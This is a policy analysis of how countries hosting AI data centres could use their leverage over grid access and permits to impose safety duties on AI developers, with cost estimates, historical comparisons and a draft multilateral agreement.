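The economist Raymond Vernon described this shift in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Scholars call it the obsolescing bargain, and *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how it works. At first the investor has the stronger position, because it can choose among several countries and may be the only party able to extract the host's copper or oil, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has built a mine, it can't move it. Local firms learn the business, so the host needs the investor less, and a government that sees large profits leaving the country starts to think the original terms were too generous. It then raises taxes, adds conditions or, in the extreme case, seizes the mine.

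The nationalisations of the early 1970s fitted this account, but even then some companies protected themselves. When Chile nationalised its American-owned copper mines in 1971, Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, obtained nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing. In Canada, oil companies defeated the National Energy Program by moving drilling rigs abroad, cancelling new investments and enlisting the US government. AI companies have similar options. Nscale's largest shareholder is Aker, a Norwegian group with influence at home, and the US government could threaten a host's chip supply.

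The theory did worse when researchers tested it on manufacturing. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, concluded that where technology keeps changing and companies integrate their operations across borders, a company's bargaining power erodes very slowly and may even grow. A host that depends on the parent company for each new generation of technology has good reason not to drive it away. Eden and colleagues describe a study of the Mexican car industry which found that the government's bargaining power was greatest when the carmakers first wanted to enter its market, and declined as they became part of the local economy.

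A data centre is like a mine in that its grid connection is fixed to one place and hard to replace. It is also like a high-technology factory because its chips come from abroad and soon become outdated, so the host needs the company to keep investing.

### What a company would leave behind

Chips and other IT equipment make up about 80 percent of the capital cost of an AI data centre, and the owner can remove them. If the $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE divides in the same way, about $24 billion will go on equipment and $6 billion on buildings, power and cooling that must stay in Abu Dhabi. An owner that left would therefore abandon much less of its investment than the owner of a mine that cost the same.

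Moving the equipment would still be expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that owners replace their chips every four years. If $24 billion of equipment loses its value evenly over that time, it loses $500 million a month, whether or not it is in use. A three-month move would waste $1.5 billion. The owner would also need another building with enough power and liquid cooling for the machines, and might need American permission to ship them.

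The host's bargaining power rises and falls with the same four-year cycle. It is greatest just after new chips are delivered. Three years later, the equipment has lost three-quarters of its value, and the owner must soon decide whether to buy the next generation for this site or another one. The owner of a data centre with a twelve-year life would make this decision three times, including the original investment.

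Some companies at a site also have much more to lose than others. At Narvik, Nscale has the buildings and Microsoft has a contract worth billions of dollars. OpenAI, which withdrew as a prospective tenant before signing anything, might use the site only as Microsoft's customer. A developer in that position could save its model's weights and continue elsewhere if it had spare chips. Norway therefore has the least leverage over the developer, and Nscale and Microsoft could lose the developer's business if they passed a safety duty on to it.

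### The cost of a delay

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model that gives the most detailed public estimates of what a host's rules might cost. They modelled a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia GB200 chips in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. They estimated costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years, added the value of the business beyond that period, and discounted future cash flows at about 6 percent a year after inflation. They averaged the results of two cases, in which the owner either waits for a grid connection or runs gas turbines or engines on the site in the meantime.

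On these assumptions, an American site is worth about $10 billion over its life. Time affects that value more than any of the costs considered.

| Change at a 100-megawatt US site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| Opening six months late | $353 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Opening eighteen months late | $877 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
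| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

A full site would at first earn nearly $200 million a month. A three-month delay would cost the owner less than one month's revenue, because the owner would receive most of the delayed money later instead of losing it.

The figures are less precise than they look. Companies keep much of the relevant data secret, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only low to moderate confidence in their construction times outside the United States. They relied mainly on two projects for India's grid. The model also discounts in whole years, which makes a six-month delay appear to cost more than half as much as a one-year delay. A 100-megawatt site is too small for frontier training today, but most costs rise in proportion to capacity, so the percentages should be similar for a one-gigawatt site.

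### The UAE's advantage and a three-month review

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that before the war a site in the UAE was worth 3.5 percent more than one in the United States. This location advantage, the extra value a company gets from building there rather than at its next-best site, comes to $350 million on $10 billion. A safety review that delayed opening by three months would erase about half of the advantage, and a six-month delay would erase all of it. For a one-gigawatt site like Stargate UAE, the advantage would be about $3.5 billion and a three-month delay would cost about $1.8 billion.

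A review costs this much only if it delays the site's opening. Building takes about 22 months in the UAE, so officials could examine security plans and reporting systems during construction. Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months, partly because air-quality permitting and construction went ahead at the same time.

Stopping chips after a site opens is more expensive, because the owner loses working time from equipment that is already ageing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a site's value. If a fall in revenue reduces value in the same proportion, stopping every chip for two weeks twice a year would cut revenue by almost 8 percent and value by 13 percent, or $1.3 billion. Tests that did not stop the chips but cost $10 million a year would reduce the site's value by about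 $120 million at the model's discount rate, before tax.

| Safety duty at a 100-megawatt site | Approximate cost | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Review that finishes during construction | Staff time | Comply |
| Tests costing $10 million a year | $120 million | Comply |
| Review that delays opening by three months | $178 million | Comply if other sites are slower; otherwise consider them |
| All chips idle for four weeks a year | $1.3 billion | Avoid the duty or leave |

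The last duty would rarely cost the full amount, since an owner could use chips for inference while a training run was on hold. But a company that objected to a rule on training might obey it by using the site only for inference and training somewhere else. The host would keep the jobs and tax revenue but have no frontier training left to regulate.

The war has probably removed the UAE's advantage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a short war that delays construction by six months, raises building costs by 10 percent and adds an annual insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the capital cost. An Emirati site is then worth 1.7 percent less than an American one. In a longer war, with a year's delay, a 20 percent rise in building costs and a 1 percent premium, it is worth 7.8 percent less and the UAE falls to sixth place. Insurance may cost more than the model assumes, since one estimate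 put war cover in the Gulf at 5 percent of the insured value, five times the rate in the longer-war case.

Construction has so far gone better than these scenarios assume. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi were complete 19 months after the presidents unveiled the campus, although they may not yet have running chips. The later phases are more exposed because the Emirati authorities are still redesigning them.

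Even before the war, the UAE's lead over the United States depended on the model's assumption that a chip earns the same revenue in every country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked rental prices for an older generation of chips and found most of the countries within 10 percent of one another. But by their own estimate of how value responds to revenue, a 2 percent difference in revenue would be worth about 3.4 percent of a site's value, almost the whole Emirati advantage. The estimated cost of delay is more reliable, because it compares the same site with and without the delay.

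The model doesn't include Norway. The closest comparison is Finland, which has a similar climate and relatively quick permitting, and it ranks below the United States. Finland would rank higher only if American projects took about a year longer than they do now. A cool climate saves about $60 million compared with a hot one, which is less than a three-month delay costs. New Norwegian projects are probably in a weaker position than Finnish ones for now, because Statnett, Norway's grid operator, has stopped reserving grid capacity.

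### Companies that build in several countries

These rankings matter less if a company needs more than one site. Suppose a data centre in Norway is worth $9.5 billion and one in the United States is worth $10 billion. A company with chips for only one of them will build in the United States, and Norway has no bargaining power. If the company has enough chips and customers for both, and no second American site with power, it would give up $9.5 billion by turning Norway down, so a duty that costs $120 million would hardly affect its decision.

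Companies' behaviour offers some support for this view. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that the company's biggest problem is a shortage of power. New data centres can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia and up to ten in the Netherlands. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found that building and running a 100-megawatt site costs about the same in the UAE as in the United States, and suggested that American companies may be interested in building there partly as a hedge against delays at home. The cost comparison leaves out differences in how long large sites wait for a grid connection, which is the delay they would be hedging against.

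Nscale also found new customers, Microsoft and Google, for the capacity that OpenAI gave up in Norway and Britain. A host can more easily withstand a tenant's departure if other companies want the site.

But the argument depends on power staying scarcer than chips. If chips became the main constraint, every chip installed in Norway would be one fewer in Texas, and companies would compare the two places closely again. They would also do so if demand for AI fell. The United States also received more than three-quarters of new compute in early 2026, so companies were still finding most of the power they needed there.

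### Operating sites and expansion

A government can refuse a permit for a planned site or make the company wait. If it asks too much, the company abandons the project and there is nothing to regulate. Once a site is operating, the government can inspect the machines, examine the records and stop a particular job. Stopping an entire 100-megawatt site for a day would cost about $6.5 million in revenue when the chips are new, and is a more believable threat than closing the site permanently.

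The company can retaliate by sending its next chips elsewhere, and it may have a claim for compensation if the government breaks a promise. Both sides therefore have to consider future negotiations as well as the present one. Eden and colleagues propose replacing Vernon's single shift of power with a series of bargains over many policies, which describes Norway's position well. The government is negotiating with the same industry over grid access, a licence and national ownership, and can offer a concession on one in exchange for the industry accepting a duty on another.

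Expansion plans, such as Nscale's at Hemnes, give the host another chance to set terms, but only while the company wants more capacity. Microsoft did not want more capacity in the Texas case that Seglsten reported.

Speed is the most valuable thing a host can offer in return. By the American figures, connecting a site a year earlier is worth about $543 million to the owner of 100 megawatts, more than four times the cost of the $10 million annual tests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend fast lanes for projects that meet a government's criteria, such as using clean energy or paying for grid upgrades. Australia has promised regulatory priority to data centres that serve its national interests. A host could add safety duties to these criteria, and a company that didn't want them could stay in the ordinary queue. Norway would need a new law for this, since it can currently move customers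 up the queue only for national security.

In Abu Dhabi, the government partly shares the company's interests. Eden and colleagues list bringing the host government into the business among the ways investors keep a bargain from shifting in the host's favour after they have invested. G42's role in Stargate UAE has this effect, whether or not the partners intended it.

### Competition among hosts

Eden and colleagues use the term "locational tournaments" for contests in which cities offer incentives to attract investors. National governments now compete for data centres in much the same way:

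- India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign data-centre operators. For an eligible 100-megawatt site it could be worth more than $500 million, about as much as opening a year earlier.
- Britain's AI Growth Zones promise cheaper electricity and grid connections up to five years sooner.
- France has identified twelve sites where it has already dealt with land permits, and four near power stations that could connect almost immediately.
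- The Nordic countries have offered various combinations of low energy taxes, faster permits and investment in the grid.

These offers concern money and time. None includes looser AI safety rules, and hosts have few such rules to loosen. The closest to such an offer is Saudi Arabia's draft law on data embassies, which would presumably attract some developers if Norway required tests during training.

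The incentives are so large that a modest safety duty probably would not decide such a contest. India's tax holiday is worth about four times the $10 million that annual tests would cost, so a host could impose the tests and still offer companies a net benefit. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think governments should not subsidise such a profitable industry at all, and should shorten approvals instead.

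Fear of losing investment can stop a government from making rules even if no company would leave. The Norwegian government cited the risk of losing investment when it opposed a data-centre licence, but changed its mind in November 2026. Yet Finland had stricter requirements than Norway and still ranks third or fourth of the ten countries in the Carnegie model. Norway could also hardly have connected all the projects in its grid queue anyway.

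### Reasons projects have stalled or moved

No country has yet made a developer test its models as a condition of using a local data centre, so there is no direct evidence of how companies would respond. The closest evidence concerns other obstacles, and it shows that companies do move when a place makes them wait. In the United States, developers avoid difficult local politics and permitting by choosing states where both are easier. Phillips-Robins and colleagues based their American construction times on places such as Texas because large projects are not going ahead in the stricter states. Some developers have reportedly turned from Germany to Belgium because Germany's grid is congested.

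Nscale's problems show how hard it can be to isolate the effect of regulation. ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026) reports that Nscale's data centre at Glomfjord, Norway, is probably six months late. The causes included restrictions by local authorities, slow construction, a transformer fire and leaks in the cooling system. A lack of grid power is a likely reason Microsoft withdrew from Nscale's site in Essex, but Microsoft has not confirmed this and declined to comment to Reuters, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). Nscale is looking for other sources of power for the site, according to Wheatley's *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (2026).

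Opponents of host regulation are most likely to cite Stargate UK, because OpenAI itself mentioned regulation when it paused the project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company's April 2026 statement that it would proceed "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. OpenAI did not say which regulation it meant. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) took it to be copyright law, while Quinn, in *OpenAI Pauses Plans for Stargate UK*, linked the pause to uncertainty about Britain's AI rules more generally.

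Copyright is the more convincing explanation for the pause. According to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*, the British government first planned to exempt AI training from copyright, but musicians and other artists objected. Ministers settled in late March on an interim policy that denied AI developers free use of protected material for training, and OpenAI announced its pause about two weeks later. Britain had no AI safety statute for OpenAI to object to, and Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, responded to the pause by calling for a general AI bill.

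The complaint about energy is plausible too. Industrial electricity costs about three times as much in Britain as in the United States. In the Carnegie model, the loss of value rises in proportion to the electricity price, so tripling the price at an American site would reduce its value by about $880 million, or nearly 9 percent. Typical British projects also take ten months longer to build.

But OpenAI had other reasons to pause. It was cutting its spending plans before a stock-market listing, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* reports that its planned infrastructure spending had fallen from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion by 2030. Bill McCluggage, a former British government technology official, told Computer Weekly that the pause might also be a way to press ministers for more support. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat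 peer, called the complaint about regulation "laughable", since the rest of Europe has similar copyright problems and plenty of regulation.

OpenAI also had very little to abandon. It had agreed only to explore renting up to 8,000 chips at first and possibly 31,000 later. At Cobalt Park in north-east England, the only location the partners had named, nobody had applied for planning permission for new data-centre capacity or started building it. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI still planned to expand its London office. In Vernon's account, an investor is in its strongest position at this stage, when it is free to leave and can ask for better terms before spending much money.

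Google's decision to take Nscale's London data centre suggests that British conditions did not drive away AI companies in general, since Google faces the same copyright law and much the same energy market. However, copyright rules on training matter less to a company that wants the chips for inference. If copyright did influence OpenAI, a host that regulates training may find another tenant for a site, but the training may still take place in another country.

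## How several host states could pool their jurisdiction

A company that dislikes Norway's terms can threaten to build in Finland, or the reverse. Neither threat works if both governments impose the same safety duties. Suppose a 100-megawatt site would be worth the same in either country, and annual tests would reduce its value by $120 million. If only Norway requires the tests, the company gains $120 million by choosing Finland. If both countries require them, the company can avoid them only by building elsewhere.

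Pooling stops the Nordic countries from bargaining away whatever location advantage they have, but it does not make them more attractive than Texas. A group of hosts can impose duties that cost companies up to the difference in value between its best site and the best site elsewhere. That difference is small, or negative, whenever companies can still get power quickly in the United States.

An agreement would also make better use of inspectors. Few people can read a training log or judge a test for dangerous abilities, and AI companies pay such people well. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 12 days on 100,000 chips, so a team that Norway hired to follow one such run a year would have little to do for the rest of the year. The same team could follow perhaps 20 runs a year across several countries. Inspectors who shared their records could also add up the computing power used in a run that a developer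 had split between members, which no single host can do.

### Port-state control

Port-state control, the inspection of foreign ships by the country whose port they enter, is the closest legal model. The state whose flag a ship flies is mainly responsible for its safety, but owners can register ships in states that check very little. In March 1978 the supertanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany. IAPH's *Paris Memorandum of Understanding* recounts that the public outcry pushed European governments towards stricter rules, and that fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum in January 1982. It took effect that July and replaced a 1978 agreement made in The Hague, according to the Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*.

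The Memorandum is an understanding between maritime authorities rather than a treaty between states, and the authorities have amended it 46 times. It now has 28 members, including Norway and Canada. The other members suspended Russia in May 2022.

The *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (Centre for International Law, 2019) sets out the procedure. Each ship's risk profile, held in a shared information system, determines how often and how closely inspectors examine it. If they find a defect that is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, they normally detain the ship until the owner removes the hazard. The owner then pays for the inspection and may appeal, but an appeal does not release the ship. Members should also refuse entry to repeatedly detained ships from poorly performing flag states, for at least three months at the first refusal, 12 at the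 second and 24 at the third.

Paris MoU members made 16,474 inspections in 2025, according to the MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They found deficiencies in 9,879 (60 percent) but ordered only 688 detentions (4.18 percent) and 19 bans. Members of the Tokyo MOU, a similar agreement in the Asia-Pacific region, made a record 35,546 inspections that year, according to its *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

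The members also publish each flag's inspection record. Between 2023 and 2025 they detained Norwegian-flagged ships in 1.3 percent of inspections and Cameroonian-flagged ships in 32 percent. These figures show that port states use their powers routinely, though they do not measure how much safer shipping has become. The detention rate is higher than before the pandemic, and the Paris MoU has found no single cause.

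The most useful shipping rule for AI is that ships of non-parties get "no more favourable treatment". Ships from a country that never joined the convention on safety at sea must still meet the convention's standards in a member's port. An AI agreement could likewise apply to American companies in Norway even if the United States had not signed it. Hosts could also copy the rules on appeals and bans, so that a suspension order would take effect at once even if the developer appealed, and a developer that repeatedly hid training runs would lose access to data centres in every member state.

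The comparison with shipping fails because AI developers don't need to use data centres in the region where they sell. A ship carrying goods to Rotterdam has to enter a port in the region because the buyers are there, but a developer can train a model in Texas and sell it in Rotterdam without using any chips in Europe. Even in shipping, vessels that avoid the region's ports escape the system. The 2025 report describes possibly substandard ships that pass through members' coastal waters without calling at a port there.

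Port inspectors also enforce standards that already exist. The Memorandum lists 17 conventions and protocols, and each authority applies only those that are in force and its state has joined. No comparable convention on AI safety exists, so the hosts would have to write the standards as well as enforce them. A ship also builds up an inspection record as it visits one port after another. A data centre stays in one country, so the shared record for AI would have to track the developer and its models across countries.

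### The Parties to the Nauru Agreement

Eight Pacific island states used a joint agreement to get better terms from foreign tuna companies. The Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea and Solomon Islands signed the Nauru Agreement in 1982, and Tuvalu joined later. Each state controls fishing up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, but few had their own fleets, and the foreign companies could set the governments against each other in negotiations.

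In 2007 the parties began to introduce the Vessel Day Scheme. Under the scheme, they set a total number of fishing days, divide the days among themselves and sell them to foreign fleets at or above a common minimum price. The minimum was $5,000 a day in 2012 and $8,000 from 2015. Their combined revenue rose from about $60 million in 2010 to about $500 million a year by the end of the decade. With roughly 45,000 days on sale, the $8,000 minimum alone would bring in $360 million. Some of the rise came from demand for tuna and competition between fleets, but the common minimum stopped the parties from underselling one another.

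The parties also regulated fishing outside their own waters. They had no territorial authority over two areas of high seas that their zones surround, so they made staying out of those areas a condition of every licence. Host states could likewise set conditions on the parts of a training run that take place elsewhere. Norway cannot inspect a site in Texas, but it can deny a developer the use of chips in Norway unless the developer reports the Texan part of the run.

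These states also faced retaliation. In 1984 Solomon Islands seized an American tuna boat, the *Jeanette Diana*. The United States, which did not then accept that coastal states could control migrating tuna, banned tuna imports from the country. Three years later the United States signed a treaty with the Pacific island states and agreed to pay for access. The islands' unity helped, and so did the Cold War. Kiribati had sold fishing rights to the Soviet Union in 1985, and the American government wanted no more such deals.

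Fishing companies have less choice of location than AI companies do. Tuna swim between the members' zones, and members can trade fishing days with one another to allow for this, but a fleet that wants this stock has to come to this part of the Pacific. By common estimates, the members' waters supply nearly half of the world's skipjack, the main species in canned tuna. An AI company can put its chips wherever it has power and permission to import them. It can't move a grid connection in Narvik, but it can use gas turbines in West Virginia instead.

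### An agreement clause by clause

An agreement among host states could combine the Memorandum's inspections with the island states' common minimum. The wording below is a rough draft, and its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

| Clause | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Sites covered | Every data centre on a party's territory that can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days |
| Common duties | Operators and developers register chips, identify large customers, protect model weights, report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP in advance, including any part abroad, test the models and suspend jobs on order |
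| Equal treatment | The duties apply whoever owns, operates or rents the site; companies from non-party states get no more favourable treatment |
| Mutual recognition | Each party accepts another's inspection or test of the same model version, unless it has clear grounds for doubt |
| No undercutting | No party offers weaker duties, a freeze on safety law or foreign legal status for the computing in order to attract a site |
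| Retaliation | If a non-party penalises a party for applying the agreement, the others meet within 14 days and, for a year, refuse projects diverted from that party |
| Entry into force | Registers and reporting start with three parties; tests and suspensions start when the parties host 40 percent of AI compute outside the United States and China |

The first threshold is deliberately low, because a limit that covered only giant campuses would miss most of the world's AI compute, and developers can link smaller sites. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, it covers any site with about 3,900 chips or more, which would need roughly 8 megawatts. The duties are the ones a single host could impose, and inspectors would check them with the same meters, logs and reruns of declared work. EU members such as Finland might need the EU's permission to add these duties, or the EU could join the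 agreement itself.

The Memorandum requires inspections "without discrimination as to flag". A similar promise of equal treatment would protect companies, and it would also help Norway answer a claim that its rules targeted foreign owners.

Mutual recognition would save a developer from repeating the same tests in every country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose it for allied countries, to simplify approvals. It depends on regulators trusting each other's inspections, and other regulators would need more than a signed report to trust an Emirati inspection of G42's campus. The Memorandum bars inspectors from having a commercial interest in the port or the ship. The AI agreement could also require every inspection team to include someone from another party.

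The ban on undercutting would leave members free to compete on taxes, electricity prices and speed. It would rule out data embassies for frontier training but not those that only store government records.

Retaliation is much harder to deal with. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) considers a different coalition, one that pools research, industry and public purchasing, but expects even that to provoke the US government. American officials could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten end-use rules in cloud contracts, use security relationships to discourage members or impose tariffs on semiconductors. The paper's suggested defences include diversified suppliers, portable workloads and strategic stocks of chips.

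Stocks would be expensive. At Stargate UAE's prices, equipment for 2 gigawatts costs about $48 billion, so a 5 percent reserve would cost $2.4 billion. With chips replaced every four years, the reserve would lose $600 million of value a year. The clause in the table is cheaper. A company could not escape a penalty on Norway by moving its project to Finland, so it would have a reason to lobby the US government against the penalty. But the clause is weaker than a stock because Norway would still be short of chips.

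The draft's requirement that members hold a set share of compute before it fully enters into force has a precedent in shipping. The 2004 convention on ships' ballast water could enter into force only after 30 states with 35 percent of the world's merchant tonnage had joined. That took until 2017, after Finland's accession met the tonnage requirement. Thirteen years would be far too long for AI, so the draft lets three states begin with registers and reports. Because the compute threshold applies later, each host can be confident that it will not be the only one telling companies to pause.

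### How much compute a group would cover

No public source gives a complete and current share of world compute for every country, so any estimate of coverage is rough. Europe should have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026, and the EU had just under 5 percent of world compute in 2025. If those 2 gigawatts are about 5 percent of the world total, each percentage point is about 400 megawatts. The two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi would then add half a percentage point once they are full of chips.

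Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centres will use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Dividing the forecast for Europe in 2031 by 100 gigawatts gives the largest share that each group could expect.

| Members | Share of world AI compute now | Share outside the US and China now | Upper limit around 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany and Norway | Less than 5% | Less than 45% | 12% |
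| All of Europe | About 5% | 28–45% | 21% |
| Europe and the UAE | About 5.5% | 31–50% | 26% |
| Every country except the US and China | 11–18% | 100% | No estimate |

The upper limits assume that companies build everything in the European forecast and the entire 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Neither is likely to be finished on time, given the delays at Narvik and the redesign in the UAE.

The ranges in the third column come from the two estimates of compute outside the United States and China, 11 percent and 18 percent. Europe would pass the 40 percent trigger on the lower estimate but not the higher one. The agreement would therefore have to name a body to count the compute, or a company's lawyers could dispute whether the duty to suspend a job was in force.

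Future building sites matter more than existing chips. If the forecast is right, Europe will add almost 4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity a year until 2031. OpenAI alone may want about 5 gigawatts a year in 2026 and 2027. Companies that need that much could avoid any single European country, but they would find it hard to avoid Europe entirely. A group that included most of the Nordic countries, France and the UAE would be much harder to avoid than Norway alone.

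None of these figures measures frontier training, where the group's known coverage is close to zero.

### The comparison with oil exporters

The comparison with OPEC rests on the claim by Phillips-Robins and colleagues that taking even a single-digit share of compute offline could inflict "real costs". The 1973 oil shock gives this claim some support, since Arab exporters cut output by about 7 percent of world production late that year and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Drivers and power stations could not switch to another fuel, and few producers elsewhere had spare capacity.

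The supply of compute grows faster than the supply of oil. If world AI compute doubles in a year, losing 5 percent of it sets the total back by less than a month. Losing all 18 percent outside the United States and China would set it back by about three and a half months. That delay would matter to a company in a close race, but it would not resemble the oil shock of 1973.

During their embargo, Arab exporters earned more on each barrel they still sold. If European governments switched off 2 gigawatts of chips, the price of renting the remaining chips might rise, but American companies would receive most of the gain because they own most of those chips. The idle equipment in Europe would lose about $1 billion of value a month at Stargate UAE's prices, and its owners might claim compensation. European businesses that rely on nearby data centres would also lose their services, whereas an oil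 exporter can keep its own petrol stations open during an embargo.

A shutdown could still hurt some companies badly. Some customers must keep their data in Europe, so Microsoft could not simply serve them from Texas. This supports the claim about "real costs", which is more modest than the comparison with OPEC suggests. A shutdown would mainly hurt operators with European customers, and would do much less harm to a developer that trains in America.

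Carrying out the threat of a shutdown might also end its usefulness. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own suppliers (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). AI companies could respond to one shutdown by placing their next sites elsewhere. Refusing permits and grid connections for new sites is a better threat because it leaves no equipment idle and needs no emergency powers, but it works only while electricity is scarce.

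### If frontier training stays in the United States and China

A group of host states could not then examine a frontier model during its development, but it could still reduce some risks, most practically by setting common security standards. A company that serves users from data centres in ten countries may store copies of its model weights in all ten, and a thief needs to breach only the least secure site. Common standards would help protect models whether they were trained in Texas or Norway.

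Hosts could also limit the use of unreleased models for AI research. A company might move this kind of inference abroad when it runs short of electricity at home. In an emergency, hosts could stop a dangerous model on their territory within hours if they had agreed in advance who gives the order, but copies in the United States would keep running unless American officials acted too.

The agreement might matter most if the US government later restricted training. Companies would then look for sites abroad, where common duties would already apply. American officials might therefore come to see the agreement as useful.

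Scher and colleagues, by contrast, argue that an agreement has to start with the United States and China. They want to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at every cognitive task. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years before developers elsewhere did. In their plan, the two governments lead from the beginning and use security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions to bring in other countries. The plan keeps the number of decision-makers small so that the rules can change quickly.

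They are right that a halt has to start with the United States and China. States that host at most 18 percent of compute and no known frontier training cannot stop the race, and a strict limit would only send their tenants away. But host states can begin reporting, security and inspection measures without American or Chinese consent, and their estimate implies that a deal between the two powers would fail within a few years unless other countries enforced it. Their draft would also let states with "specific leverage over AI development" join its governing council. A group of hosts with working inspections would have a better claim to a seat than a country that had only signed declarations.

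### Access, investment and alignment with the United States

Safety duties compete with other things a host might ask for in return for land and power. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches, none of which has safety as its main purpose: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with the US or China, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and hedging by using AI from several sources.

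**Access to frontier models** is the most urgent rival aim. In June 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A country whose hospitals, banks and armed forces depend on such models has good reason to want guaranteed access more than a test report. It could offer a secure site in exchange, and a developer with large investments abroad would also have reasons to oppose a cut-off.

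But the developer can't promise to disobey its own government, so the guarantee might fail in the crisis the host feared. Promises also depend on the tenant staying. OpenAI had promised Norwegian start-ups priority access, but it gave up its planned place at Narvik after nine months.

The case for **investment and tax revenue** is also strong. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that if AI moves income from workers to companies, countries without the relevant businesses could lose tax revenue with nothing to replace it. The Pacific island states show how much a common minimum price can raise. A new 100-megawatt site would earn about $2.4 billion a year at first, so a joint levy of 1 percent would raise $24 million, more than twice the $10 million that annual tests might cost.

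A levy could pay for inspections. But a company adds taxes and safety costs together when it compares sites, so a host that demands a high levy has less room to demand tests. Most governments are currently offering incentives instead.

**Alignment with the United States** offers chips, military protection and a place in American supply chains. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on minerals, semiconductors and compute, had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Joining such a group makes sense for a country that cannot replace American chips and thinks the US government will listen to its allies on safety.

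Governments that join Pax Silica may lose the freedom to form other groups. Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter telling governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings thinks the immediate target is China's new AI organisation, but notes that the wording could also cover groups unconnected to China. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If it did, a hosts' agreement that delayed American training runs would probably draw an objection, while one that required the same security records as American export rules would be easier to defend.

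Any of these aims could be combined with a modest set of duties. Tests that cost $120 million over the life of a $10 billion site would equal about 1 percent of its value. The aims conflict mainly with the power to suspend work, because a government that depends on a company for its AI services, tax revenue or chip licences will hesitate to stop that company's work, whatever its law allows. In a group, one member's officials could order the suspension under rules that all had agreed. This would spread the blame, but the host government would still depend on the company.

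### The September call and the Paris Call

Governments outside the United States and China made two prominent joint statements on frontier AI in autumn 2026, and neither places a duty on states that host data centres. Norway and Finland led the earlier one, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September. It was signed by the president of the European Commission and by leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Singapore and the UAE.

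The signatories want companies' safety protocols to include mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Such an institution could use host states' inspectors, but the call does not mention data centres or compute. Testing before deployment would not cover training, or models that a company keeps for its own use.

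The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting that President Macron hosted. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the day after the meeting. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it was too weak.

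The Paris Call goes further than the September call by covering training, which matters to hosts. Developers promise to have ways to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Signatories also commit to comply strictly, throughout a model's life, with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. Norway could argue that Nkom is such an authority for any model that a Microsoft customer trains at Narvik. The declaration is not enforceable, but Microsoft, or a developer that had also signed, would find it awkward to reject a Norwegian testing rule outright.

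Coverage of the other parties is limited. Nscale and G42, which run the buildings in Narvik and Abu Dhabi, did not sign the Paris Call. The UAE and Germany signed only the September statement, and France, Japan and Britain signed only the November one. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both. These five would be enough to start the registers and reporting in the draft agreement, although Bahrain would have to exclude frontier training from its law on foreign jurisdiction over cloud services.
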